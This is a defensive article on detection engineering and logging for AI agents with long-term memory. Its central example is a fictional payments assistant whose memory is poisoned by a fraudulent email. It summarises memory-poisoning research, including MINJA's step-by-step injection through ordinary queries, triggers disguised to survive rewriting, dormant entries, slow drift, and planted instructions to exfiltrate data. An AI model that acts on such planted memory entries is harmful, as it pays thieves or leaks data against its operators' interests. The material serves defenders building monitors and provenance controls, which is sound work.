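# Detection engineering for AI agents with memory: what to log and when to raise an alert

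## Agents with memory and the work of writing detections

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model picks an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. Many agents also keep memory, which is text that remains after the session in which the agent stored it and can appear in the model's input weeks later. Detection engineering comes from computer security. *Detection Engineering* (2025), a blog series by the security company NVISO, defines it as the practice of designing, developing, testing and maintaining the logic that detects threats.

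Memory makes detections harder to write because a cause and its effect can be weeks apart. An agent can store a false statement, work normally for three weeks, and then send money to a thief because of that statement. Someone who looks only at the last day sees an agent with a legitimate task making a permitted payment.

### One run, from the request to the last action

A payments assistant at a fictional company reads emails from suppliers, keeps notes about them, looks up invoices and may pay up to 5,000 euros without approval. It completes 10,000 runs a day, where a run is one execution of the agent from the request to its last action.

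Suppose a clerk asks an agent to pay whatever a supplier is owed today. The software around the model, usually called the framework, combines standing instructions, tool descriptions, the clerk's request, and perhaps some notes from memory into one long text and sends it to the model. As OpenAI describes the loop, the model then either produces a final response or requests a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments ("find invoice", with the supplier's name). The framework, not the model, runs the call, appends the output to the text, and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message for the user.

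For the clerk's request, the agent might make three tool calls to find the invoice, look up the supplier's account and make the payment. This takes four passes through the model, with the last producing the message to the clerk. On each pass the model works from the text it is given, so anything that enters that text early in the run can affect every later step.

The text cannot grow forever because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) for one call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, notes that this limit covers input and output together. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in one turn can use up the window. Frameworks therefore trim and summarise the text, and many move some of it into a store outside the window.

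### Where memory sits

The context window is the shortest-lived kind of memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey by Du (2026), calls the window's current contents working memory. When the session ends, anything not copied elsewhere is lost.

Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes memory kept as notes in a directory of files, which the model can create, read, edit, rename and delete. The model only requests these operations, but the customer's application performs them on storage the customer controls, so the customer is well placed to record them.

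A searchable store holds many short pieces of text and returns the few that best match a query. The common design turns each piece into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Such a store scales to millions of records, but Du notes that it can only be used to find the most similar record, not to determine what caused what. An investigator will mostly want to know the causes. Other systems use ordinary databases, which keep those relations but require more design work up front.

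Agents also rely on summaries. Some are used within one session, as in Anthropic's compaction, where the server summarises a conversation as it nears the context window's limit. Others carry over between sessions, such as a progress log that the agent updates before one session closes and reads when the next opens. Summaries lose information. Du gives the example of a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly, which survives one round of summarising but is gone by the third. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a safety instruction could disappear from the summaries while a false note remains intact in a file.

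The wording of an entry can also change after it is stored. In Google Cloud's *Memory Bank quickstart with ADK*, a tutorial for Google's agent-building kit, a car assistant's memory holds the sentence "I like the temperature 71 degrees". When the user later asks for warmer mornings, the memory service merges both wishes into one new sentence and overwrites the old one. The agent makes no tool call to write either version. A callback, code that the framework runs after each turn, sends recent events to the service, which writes the entry. The agent that later reads an entry may also be different from the one that produced it, because several agents can share a store, as Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes.

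Du puts the whole arrangement into two equations, given here in simplified type:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first line, the model π produces the action a at step t from the current input x, whatever the read operation R fetches from the memory M, and the current goals g. In the second, the update operation U produces the next state of the memory from the old state, the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward signal r. U can merge and delete as well as add. Each line uses the other's output, which is why Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps. A log of only inputs and actions leaves out the state of M, which can change between two runs and lead to different actions even when x and g are the same.

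### Two ways an entry reaches the model

*Memory in the LLM Era* (2026), another survey, lists memory reads and writes among an agent's tool calls, along with searches and requests to other programs. Only one of the two kinds of memory read is a tool call, so this list leaves out the other.

In an agent-requested read, the model retrieves a memory entry through a tool call. In Anthropic's example, a user wants help with a customer service ticket. The model calls the memory tool to view its directory, and the application returns a list of two files, one with customer service guidelines and one with refund policies. The model makes a second call to open the guidelines, receives the text, and continues with the ticket. Both reads appear in any log of tool calls. The first is nearly automatic because Anthropic's interface adds an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything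 else, while in the second the model selects which file to open.

In a framework read, the surrounding software fetches the entry and places it in the model's input without a tool call. Google's kit supports both kinds of read. With LoadMemoryTool, the model decides when it needs a memory, while with PreloadMemoryTool, the framework retrieves memories automatically and adds them to the standing instructions. *Class PreloadMemoryTool*, Google's reference page for programmers, states that the preload runs for each request to the model and that the model does not call it.

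The names could easily mislead a reader into expecting a tool-call log to contain the preload. The preload has "Tool" in its name, and the sample conversation in Google Cloud's tutorial marks the automatic fetch "(Tool Call)". When reviewing a monitoring design, it helps to check which component performed the read, whatever the documentation calls it.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model keeps notes for itself in a folder with an index file. The framework loads the first 200 lines of the index, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is less, at the start of every conversation. The model opens the detailed files behind the index only when it needs them. A false statement in the loaded part of the index would therefore reach the model without a tool call, while reading the same statement in a detailed file would leave a record of one.

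Who controls these operations also varies. Du distinguishes systems that follow fixed rules (fetch the five closest matches, summarise every so many turns), systems that let the model decide through tool calls, and newer systems that train the model to manage its memory. Trained systems develop strategies such as summarising before the window is full. These may improve performance, but they mean a monitor has to deal with memory behaviour that no developer specified.

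A memory entry can reach the model without changing what it does. Anthropic describes the notes in Claude Code as context, not enforced configuration, and does not guarantee that the model will follow them. So an entry that was in the input before a bad payment is only a possible cause. An action counts as memory-driven behaviour only if the agent would not have taken it, or would have taken it less often, without that entry.

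### The same request, a different run

Much security monitoring relies on the rarely stated assumption that a program does the same thing whenever it gets the same input. If a payroll script has opened three files every night for a year and opens a fourth tonight, somebody should investigate.

Agents break the assumption in two ways. A language model normally generates text by drawing each token from a set of probabilities, so it can answer the same input differently each time. The payments assistant might look up the invoice first on Monday and search the supplier's emails first on Tuesday, and both runs could be correct. Because the framework appends each result to the next input, a small difference at the first step can lead to very different later steps.

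The other problem is that the input is seldom identical, even when the request is. In Google Cloud's tutorial, a user asks the car assistant to fix the temperature. Its memory is empty, so it asks which temperature the user prefers. In the next session the user makes nearly the same request, and the assistant sets 71 degrees without asking. The program hasn't changed, but one stored sentence has led the assistant to act instead of ask. The memory is working as its designers intended, yet from the outside this looks the same as memory going wrong, because in both cases the agent skips a check that it used to make.

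An agent's harmless runs differ from one another, so a rule that raises an alert whenever a run differs from the previous one would go off constantly. Detection engineers need to measure how much each agent's harmless runs vary before they decide what counts as unusual.

### What happens in March

On 3 March the payments assistant reads an email containing two false claims: that the bank details of one of the company's suppliers have changed, and that the company has already approved the change. The assistant stores both claims as a note and finishes its run without making a payment.

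On 24 March a genuine invoice from that supplier falls due. The amount is right and the payment is within the assistant's limit. The note is in the model's input, and the assistant sends the money to the account in the note.

At 10,000 runs a day, about 210,000 runs took place between the two dates. The 5,000-euro limit didn't help because the amount wasn't the problem. This is a case of memory poisoning, which means putting a false or harmful entry into an agent's memory so that it steers later runs. It could have been caught at the write or at the payment, but each of these, taken alone, was something the assistant does every day.

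### From a worry to a working rule

NVISO divides the life of a detection into six phases: gathering requirements, design, development, testing and deployment, monitoring, and continuous testing. A team states the behaviour it wants to catch, finds the event that would show it, and writes the rule, then tests, tunes and eventually retires that rule.

People tend to rush the first step. "The agent is behaving oddly" is too vague to search for. A more useful description is "The assistant pays into an account that the company knows only from an email." It leads straight to the second step because it specifies the facts that some log must contain: the account that received the money and where the account number came from. If no log records where the number came from, a detection rule can't recover it.

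NVISO holds that generating and collecting such records is, strictly speaking, not part of detection engineering. That division of labour makes sense where another team already supplies good logs, but it suits agents poorly. When an agent's framework reads memory, the read may leave no record until someone adds logging for it, and the person writing the detection rule is often the first to notice the gap.

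The team writes the rule by turning the description into a query over the logs. To test it, they replay recorded attacks or simulate the behaviour and check that the rule fires. After deployment, they adjust thresholds and add exceptions for harmless cases. NVISO's monitoring phase also includes switching off rules that are no longer worth maintaining. Rules for agents may reach that point early, because a new model or memory product can change the events a rule depends on.

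Teams need to write all of this down. One established template is the Alerting and Detection Strategy (ADS) framework from the software company Palantir. O'Reilly's *Achieving Your Security Program Objectives* describes it as a standard that some security teams use and that also helps them create documentation. A leaner option is to keep the essentials in the rule file. The format documented by Wazuh, a security monitoring platform, requires the type of log, the detection logic, a severity level and a status that ranges from experimental to deprecated. A list of known false positives is optional in that format, but a team would do well to require one for an agent whose harmless runs vary this much.

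### Counting the mistakes

A detection rule can fail by raising an alert for a harmless run or by missing a harmful one, and fixing the first problem often worsens the second. SpecterOps' *Detection Spectrum* (2020) shows this with Kerberoasting, a technique for stealing passwords on Windows networks. A rule that looks for the name of one well-known Kerberoasting tool almost never raises a false alarm, because hardly anyone would give that name to a legitimate program. But it misses every attacker who renames the tool or uses a different one.

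Four numbers describe how a rule performs. Suppose a team tries one on 1,000 runs of the payments assistant, of which it knows 20 to be harmful (the counts are invented):

| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alert | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

- **Detection rate**, also called recall: the share of harmful runs that raise an alert. Here it is 16 of 20, or 80%.
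- **False-alarm rate**: the share of harmless runs that raise an alert, 49 of 980, or 5%.
- **Precision**: the share of alerts that point to a harmful run, 16 of 65, or about 25%.
- **Base rate**: the share of all runs that are harmful, 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

In this table, three alerts in four are false even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%. That rate is the share of harmless runs that trigger an alert, so when harmless runs far outnumber harmful ones, even a low rate can produce more false alerts than real ones. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, also falls as the base rate of harm falls. A rule that looks tolerable on a test set with 2% harmful runs will therefore do worse on live traffic where harm is rarer.

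## The memory problems an alert has to catch

A team has to decide which runs count as harmful before a detection rate means much. An attacker can plant an instruction, a false fact or a bad example in an agent's memory. Some entries have no effect until a certain topic comes up, and others change the agent's behaviour gradually. Memory can also go wrong without an attacker, when notes become outdated or summaries are inaccurate.

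### Writing, retrieval and use

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three stages an attack has to pass. Writing succeeds if the information the attacker cares about survives in long-term memory. Retrieval succeeds if a later query returns a memory derived from that information. Use succeeds if that memory has the intended effect on the agent.

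Each stage can fail separately. The software that writes memories may summarise or rephrase what it reads, so a search of the store for the attacker's exact words can miss a claim that is there. The agent may never retrieve a harmful memory, and the memories it does retrieve may lack the harmful part.

The stages also give a defender different amounts of time. An alert when the memory is written may come weeks before any damage, but the defender has to judge the entry before anyone has seen its effects. An alert when the agent acts comes with much better evidence, but leaves perhaps a few seconds to stop a payment.

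The number of memory writes to judge depends on the agent's design. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that writing to memory and retrieving from it aggressively helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. In prompt injection, a model follows commands hidden in text it was only meant to read. Existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

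### Planted instructions and planted facts

A planted instruction tells the agent what to do in later runs. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tests this across four sessions. In the first, a query tells the agent to look up compliance rules in the company's document repository and save any it finds. A malicious instruction enters memory this way, and the agent carries it out in a later session, when the original conversation is no longer in context. As a harmless stand-in for a real attack, the test uses the routing of emails about simulated projects.

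*When AI Remembers Too Much*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, demonstrates a similar attack on an Amazon Bedrock agent. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, the injected text altered the agent's session summaries, which carried it into later sessions. A rule that watches only the agent's own requests to save a note could miss this kind of write.

When an agent writes to memory, a monitor can look for entries that came from outside content and direct future behaviour. Wording alone is a poor guide, because users legitimately ask assistants to "always" do things. A standing instruction is a more useful signal when it comes from a source with no authority to give one. Later, the monitor can look for actions that the current request did not call for, such as adding an extra recipient to an email.

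An attacker can influence an agent by planting a false fact in its memory, without giving it an instruction. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint, in which an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page names a firm as the official emergency booking provider, and the assistant saves this to memory as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the firm.

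The note of 3 March belongs to this class. Forcepoint lists prior decisions among the things agents keep in memory, and the note contains an invented one, the company's approval of the new bank details. This is worse than a wrong account number alone, because a careful clerk would ask whether the company had approved the change, and the note says it had. A monitor could detect new bank details with an email as their only source on 3 March, and a payment to an account missing from the company's own supplier records on 24 March.

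*Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies false memories about the user that an attacker plants through a document, web page or code repository. It notes that such a memory can stay dormant and then re-emerge in several later conversations. A single false write to memory can therefore make several later runs go wrong.

### Bad examples and the MINJA attack

Some agents store completed tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples to follow. If an example is bad, the agent may repeat its steps even if the entry contains no false statement or command. *MemoryGraft* (2025) shows that poisoned records of past experience can cause lasting changes in behaviour without a trigger phrase.

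*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known attack of this type, MINJA (Memory Injection Attack). Earlier attacks required the attacker to be able to edit the memory store. The attacker in MINJA is an ordinary user who sends queries and reads the answers, and the attack relies on all users sharing one memory.

Take an agent that answers questions about medical records. The attacker wants every question about patient A to return the data of patient B:

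1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now saved under B.
2. The agent reasons from that claim, looks up B, and stores the question together with its reasoning.
3. The attacker sends further questions with less of the added claim each time. The agent still produces the wrong reasoning because it retrieves its own earlier records as examples.
4. The store ends up with records that pair an ordinary question about A with steps that look up B.
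5. Another user asks about A. The agent retrieves those records and follows them.

Dong and colleagues tested agents for medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions, running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries led the agent to produce the malicious reasoning that goes into memory, and 76.8% of later test questions about the victim drew the malicious reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for a GPT-4 agent on MIMIC-III, a hospital database, to 98.9% for the GPT-4o shopping agent. (TechRadar attributes the results to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, which are the models of a later study.)

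Performance on unrelated tasks fell by less than 2% on three of the four datasets, so a team that watched only overall task quality would probably have missed the attack. When GPT-4o screened queries using a prompt written for this attack, it flagged 131 of 135 malicious queries to the MIMIC-III agent but none of the 135 to the shopping agent.

These figures are dated, since both models have long had successors. They showed that an ordinary user account can be enough to carry out the attack. The debate in 2026 has been about how often it would work in a real deployment.

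Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) object in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that the MINJA results came from idealized conditions, with little in memory beforehand. They repeated the attack on a medical-records agent. When its memory started empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. When memory already held six genuine entries, success fell to about 6% and 0%. It rose to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten entries at a time instead of three.

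That large drop comes from a small test. Sunil and colleagues used one pair of patients and sent two poisoned queries before the test question, compared with the 15 per pair that Dong and colleagues sent in the medical setting. They also retrieved memories by counting differing characters, which favours any entry that repeats the victim's number. They predict that millions of records would make the attack very hard, but this extrapolates well beyond six entries.

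When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% on the other medical dataset and in the shopping test. Their harmless queries were unrelated to the victim, whereas two of the six entries in the later study concerned the same patient. The number of genuine entries about the same person or supplier may therefore matter more than the size of the store. If so, a new supplier is more exposed than one with years of notes.

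In the Llama test, the agent still accepted nearly every poisoned entry into memory when the six genuine entries were present, even though none changed the answer. That left as many poisoned entries for a check of the store to find as before, but a check of the agent's answers would have missed them, at least until something changed what the agent retrieved.

*MemPoison* (2026) raises a different objection, that the earlier research treated storage as direct copying. Real systems often extract and rewrite information before storing it, which can remove the harmful part. *MemPoison* then presents an attack designed to survive this step by disguising its trigger as a name, because models tend to keep names word for word. More realistic conditions therefore don't always favour the defender. *MemoryDojo* (2026) moves testing closer to real use, with sequences of up to 60 task sessions and long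 harmless conversations mixed in.

The best sign of this class of attack is a mismatch of identifiers. The stored question names patient A but the stored steps use patient B, and the later run repeats the mismatch. A monitor can compare the two identifiers without judging whether the explanation sounds plausible. Legitimate record mergers will produce the same pattern, so the rule needs a list of them.

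### Dormant entries and slow drift

A dormant entry has no effect until a condition is met. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes two attacks of this kind, Trojan Hippo and Sleeper Memory Poisoning, whose entries become active only on sensitive topics or in later sessions. The entry may look like any other when it is written, and the agent then behaves normally for days or weeks until a single run goes wrong. The signal is a sensitive action in a run that retrieves an old entry from an outside source, often for the first time.

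An agent can drift slowly without any single bad entry in its memory. Each entry moves the agent a little, perhaps towards one vendor or away from a confirmation step, and a reviewer checking them one by one could approve them all. Attackers can also split a harmful message into parts. Effective entries tend to look malicious and harmless-looking ones tend to be weak, so *MemIncept* generates sets of harmless-looking queries that bias an agent only in combination. A monitor has to compare groups of runs over time, or examine together all the entries that reached the model in one run.

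A computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied how such attacks develop. Their article on Stuff, first published by The Conversation, describes 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory, which fell into four classes: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. iXBT reports that the research paper appeared in *IEEE Access*.

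Some of these attacks were hard to tell from normal behaviour through much of an interaction. Slow drift and backdoor triggers especially could get past evaluations that judged each step separately, and their effects emerged only in later interactions. An agent's behaviour could also look more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before the attack developed.

If an agent reads a suspicious email and then behaves normally for an hour, that is weak evidence that the attack failed, and a team shouldn't close its investigation on that basis. Any memory entry from the email stays under suspicion for as long as it is in the store, even if the risk score falls.

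The study supports following an agent across sessions, but a team can't use it to estimate how many of its own runs are harmful. The researchers constructed every attack, so the 2,614 cases don't show how common attacks are. The article also doesn't give a miss rate for each class, which a team would need to predict how much a cross-session rule would add.

### Errors without an attacker

A note that was true when the agent stored it can be false by the time the agent uses it. For example, a supplier may change its payment terms, a manager may leave, or a temporary exception may expire, while the old note stays in memory. There is nothing to detect when the agent writes the note, and the problem shows up only when someone compares the note with a current record.

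Wrong summaries are different because the error exists from the start. Convective's *AI Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a post by an AI consultancy, points out that nobody reads the summary that replaces a full context, yet the agent relies on it as its only account of the past. If "the manager has not yet approved this" became "the manager approved this", the agent would base its next step on a false premise. A monitor could find the error at once by comparing the summary with the text it replaced, if that text still exists.

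Honest errors and attacks can produce the same event. An agent might pay into an old account because of a stale note, or into a thief's account because of a planted one. In both cases the account doesn't match the company's records, so one rule can catch both. The cause matters afterwards, when the team decides whether to correct one entry or search for others from the same source.

### How common the attacks are

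In February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to poison the memory of AI assistants. Over a 60-day period, its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and links. Clicking one opens the assistant with a ready-made prompt that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company, for example as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning and traces it to freely available tools for website owners.

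The finding counts attempts. It doesn't show how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the entry or how many recommendations changed. Microsoft adds that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases testers could no longer reproduce behaviours reported earlier. All the prompts contained persistence commands such as "remember", and Microsoft supplies queries to search for them, but a payment fraudster has good reason to avoid such words.

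Two public catalogues give defenders common labels for these attacks. MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, lists memory poisoning under AML.T0080, and Microsoft assigns its cases to the narrower entry AML.T0080.000, "AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory". OWASP, a software security organisation, lists Memory and Context Poisoning as ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* explains that this category covers an agent's stored context and the document stores it searches. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* makes finer distinctions, with four channels for writing to memory and six classes of attack. A team that builds its rules only from lists of attacks may miss stale notes and bad summaries.

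Demonstrations of memory poisoning still seem to outnumber real attacks. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (3 November 2026), David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that the technique is mainly demonstrated by researchers and that attackers do not yet use it widely. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. Convective's post of 2 December describes an agent's own notes as a documented path for prompt injection but gives no count of victims.

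The number of reported attacks may also be low because victims who find a wrong payment record it as ordinary invoice fraud and never examine the agent's memory. The available evidence can't show whether the true base rate is very low or somewhat higher than anyone has noticed. This uncertainty favours starting with rules that also catch honest errors, because they are useful even if no attack ever occurs.

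### Statements a team can test

A tester can cause each event described below and then check whether it raises an alert. "Outside" means a source without authority over the agent, such as a web page or a supplier's email.

| Problem | Visible at the write | Visible at the action | Detection statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | An outside source gives the agent a standing order | The agent does something the request did not call for | The agent stores an entry from an outside source that directs its behaviour in later runs. |
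| Planted false fact | A new account, contact or approval has only an outside source | The agent relies on that detail | The agent pays into an account that appears in its memory but not in the company's supplier records. |
| Bad example | The stored question and the stored steps name different people or suppliers | The same mismatch appears in a new run | A tool call uses a different patient, customer or supplier from the one in the request, and no approved merger explains it. |
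| Dormant trigger | Often nothing unusual | A sensitive action follows the retrieval of an old entry | An entry from an outside source reaches the model for the first time in a run that makes a payment or changes access rights. |
| Slow drift | Each entry looks harmless by itself | The agent skips a check more often than before | Over a fixed period, the share of similar runs without a required confirmation rises above the level measured in harmless runs. |
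| Stale note | Nothing, because the note is still true | The note disagrees with a current record | The agent acts on an entry that contradicts a newer value in the company's records. |
| Wrong summary | The summary changes or omits a condition in the original text | The agent acts as if the condition did not exist | A summary drops or reverses an approval requirement that the original text contains. |

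## Logging what the agent stores and recalls

To catch a payment to an account that the company knows only from an email, a detection rule needs a record of which memory entries were in the model's input and where each came from. Software has to log both facts as they arise, because someone may change or delete an entry before an investigation starts.

### One record for each memory event

An agent or its framework can write a memory entry, update it, delete it or merge it into a summary, and an entry can also expire. An entry reaches the model when the agent requests it or the framework retrieves it. Each of these seven events needs a log record, with shared identifiers so that a query can follow one entry from its first write to its last read.

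| Field | Events | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| `event`, `time` | All | What happened, and when? |
| `run_id`, `agent`, `user` | All | In which run, with which version of the agent, and on whose behalf? |
| `store_id`, `entry_id`, `version` | All | Which entry was it, and which wording of it? |
| `content_hash` | All | Is this the same text as in another event? |
| `content_ref` | Write, update, summary | Where can an authorised investigator read the text? |
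| `written_by`, `transformation` | Write, update, summary | Which component produced the text, and did it copy, extract, merge or summarise? |
| `origin`, `sources` | Write, update, summary | What is the least trusted material behind the text, and where is it? |
| `parents` | Write, update, summary | Which memory entries were in the model's input when it produced this one? |
| `values` | Write, update, summary | Which account numbers, addresses or approvals does the text contain? |
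| `reason` | Delete, expiry | Did a user, the agent or a time limit remove the entry? |
| `read_path` | Both reads | Did the model ask for the entry, or did the framework fetch it? |
| `query`, `limit` | Both reads | What did the search look for, and how many results could it return? |
| `results`, with rank and score | Both reads | Which entries came back, and how well did each one match? |
| `in_input`, `model_call` | Both reads | Which of those entries reached the model, and at which step? |

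The fields for writes largely follow *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace the evidence behind an agent's behaviour. It recommends that every memory write record its source type, time, authoring agent, supporting evidence, transformation and update history. Without these fields, a reviewer can examine only a note's wording, and in March that wording was based on an attacker's claims. The table omits the confidence value that the survey also recommends, because a model misled by a false email could report high confidence in the resulting note.

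When a memory entry is updated, the log should add the new version and keep the old one, because a memory service can overwrite entries, as Google's does. If the log held only the entry's identifier, an investigator would look up the current text and mistake it for what the agent read last month.

When an entry stops appearing in search results, it may have dropped in the ranking, or a scheduled job may have removed it. Logging deletions and expiries makes it possible to tell which happened. A scheduled job runs outside any agent run, so its record should name the job instead of a run. When a summary replaces stored text, its record has to point to the original so that a monitor can compare the two.

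The log should also include reads that return nothing, since an empty result can explain why an agent asked a question that it skips in later runs. The limit on how many entries a read returns also affects risk, because the attack that Sunil and colleagues repeated succeeded far more often when the agent retrieved more entries at a time. A configuration change that raises this limit can therefore expose the model to an old entry even if nobody writes a new one.

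Similarity scores depend on the model that turns text into numbers, so the log should include that model's version. A score of 0.8 may mean something different after an upgrade.

### Recording framework reads

A tool-call log records only what the model requests, so it misses any memory the framework reads on its own. On 24 March, it would show the invoice lookup and the payment but not the note.

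Saving the complete input of every model call would capture the note's text, but mixed in with the standing instructions and the clerk's request, and possibly with no identifier, version or origin. An investigator would have to read the input and recognise the note.

The memory store's programming interface is a better place to start, because both kinds of read normally pass through it. One example is *feat: Add Mem0 memory operation instrumentation* (nagkumar91, 2026), a draft contribution to OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. The draft places a recording layer around six methods of Mem0, a memory framework. The layer produces a record whenever software calls Mem0's methods for adding, searching, listing, updating or deleting entries, whether or not the model asked for the operation.

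Logging at this layer still doesn't show whether the framework passed a search result to the model or dropped it to save space. It also misses code that bypasses the interface, such as the code that loads Claude Code's index file.

A team therefore also needs to log from the code that assembles the model's input, just before each call. That code can record which entries are in the final text and whether the framework cut any of them short, but it can do this reliably only if each entry keeps its identifier until then. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory system that wraps every retrieved entry in markers containing its identifier and trust label. The system's software reads these markers directly instead of relying on the model's account of which entries it consulted, and a logger could do the same.

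Finally, the tool-call handler records whether the model initiated the read. All three recording points should attach the same run identifier, or queries can't join their records.

Searches can also be mislabelled. The draft's author had also added recording to LangChain, an agent framework that uses one search component for both document collections and memory. The first version labelled every search through that component as a memory search. The corrected version does so only when the search's metadata identifies a memory store. Teams that use a shared component should set that metadata themselves, or their memory reads will look like ordinary document searches.

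A tester can find memory reads that are missing from the log by storing a harmless entry containing an invented word, making a request that should retrieve it, and checking the model's input. If the word is there but no read record lists the entry, some path to the model isn't being logged.

### Why the origin label must come from outside the model

When a model rewrites text, the new wording no longer shows where the content came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of a web page with an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves the instruction in its own words, so it reads like one of the agent's own notes. Weeks later, a user asks about backups, and the agent recalls the note and sends the list.

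Asking the model to name the source wouldn't solve this, because the model can misidentify the source and the page can contain instructions on what to answer.

In Louck's design, monitoring software labels content by the channel it arrived through, which can be the user's prompt, an authenticated tool, the agent's own writing or an outside source. The software never infers the label from the content itself. Anything the agent derives from outside material inherits the outside label, however harmless the new wording looks. A tool's output inherits the lowest trust level among the inputs to that call, so an attacker can't make a false account number trustworthy by getting a trusted tool to repeat it.

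The label then limits what the agent can use an entry for. The agent can't use a note from an outside source to decide who receives a payment unless a user authorises that exact payment or at least two independent trusted sources, such as an internal registry and a bank's confirmation service, confirm the account. Emails that repeat the same claim don't count as confirmation, no matter how many there are.

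Louck guarantees that no entry from an outside source can cause a consequential action without that confirmation or authorisation. A program checked all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and found no violation. Louck also gives an argument that extends the result towards larger systems, but doesn't claim a complete machine-checked proof for them.

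The guarantee assumes that the labels are correct. If an attacker takes over a channel the company trusts, the monitor will label the attacker's content as trusted. In tests on eight models, attacks that disguised their origin succeeded in 68% of runs without a defence and in none with Louck's rule. This result mostly confirms that a fixed rule works when its labels are correct, and doesn't show how often a real company would label content correctly.

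In a smaller test with Mem0, which rewrites content when it stores it, the origin labels survived because the monitor kept them in its own append-only record. Across six models, the poisoned-memory attack succeeded in half of the 96 episodes run without the rule and in none of the 96 run with it. A team should therefore keep origin labels in a record that the memory product can't rewrite.

Louck also notes that labels aren't enough, because the monitor must still identify which remembered value the agent used. This is easy when an account number appears whole in both the note and the payment, but harder when the agent pieces a value together from several entries.

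### Signed lineage

An origin label is more useful when an investigator can see how the entry got it and check that nobody has altered it since. Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage stores each entry with its writer, its parent entries, and hashes of the source material and the model's input at the time of writing. The writer signs the record with a secret key, so any later change to a field invalidates the signature.

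A hash of each record goes into a Merkle log, a tree of hashes in which changing an old record also changes the hash at the top. When software deletes an entry, it adds a marker with the entry's identifier and the reason for the deletion, and the original hash stays in the log. Because the hash doesn't contain the text, a company could erase the content and still prove that the entry once existed.

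A valid signature shows who wrote an entry and that it hasn't changed, but it doesn't show that the entry is true or what the writer relied on. The March note would carry a valid signature from the payments assistant. Ouyang and Hou tested a similar case, in which an agent summarised an outside document in one session and recalled the summary in the next. With signatures alone, the system treated the summary as trusted and recorded no parents. With lineage, it recorded one parent and kept the external label.

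To pass labels along, MemLineage gives every parent p of a new entry c a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for how much p influenced c. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number means more risk:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

The new entry gets the riskiest level among the parents whose weight exceeds the threshold τ. The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything the agent had retrieved or received from a tool when it wrote the entry. The email of 3 March has level 3, so the note gets level 3, and so does any later summary of the note. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists through any number of steps as long as the weight of every link in the chain exceeds τ.

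The guarantee therefore depends on complete and strong links. MemLineage can also use a second language model to estimate the weights, which produces fewer unnecessary warnings but can let the weights shrink along a chain until the label is lost. For example, if the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 70% of the weight before it, the fifth has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label is lost at the fifth link.

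When no parent exceeds the threshold, MemLineage treats the entry as trusted by default. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the agent wrote an entry without declaring its untrusted parent, and MemLineage allowed a sensitive action. A stricter setting, which blocks sensitive actions based on entries without parents, stopped the attack but also blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which a user had stored an instruction to send an email. MemLineage also assumes that attackers can't read the signing keys or alter the software that runs the agent.

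Louck argues that lineage is the wrong basis for trust because an attacker can break a link by getting the agent to rephrase the content. Louck built a defence modelled on MemLineage that treated missing links as trusted, and 47% of the disguised attacks succeeded against it. In a follow-up with three models, treating missing links as untrusted cut the success rate of rephrasing attacks from 78% to zero, but attacks that passed through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time.

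The dispute matters less to a logging team than it seems, because both designs depend on a record of what the agent had read. Under Louck's rule, too, the system has to know that outside material contributed to a note before it can pass the outside label on.

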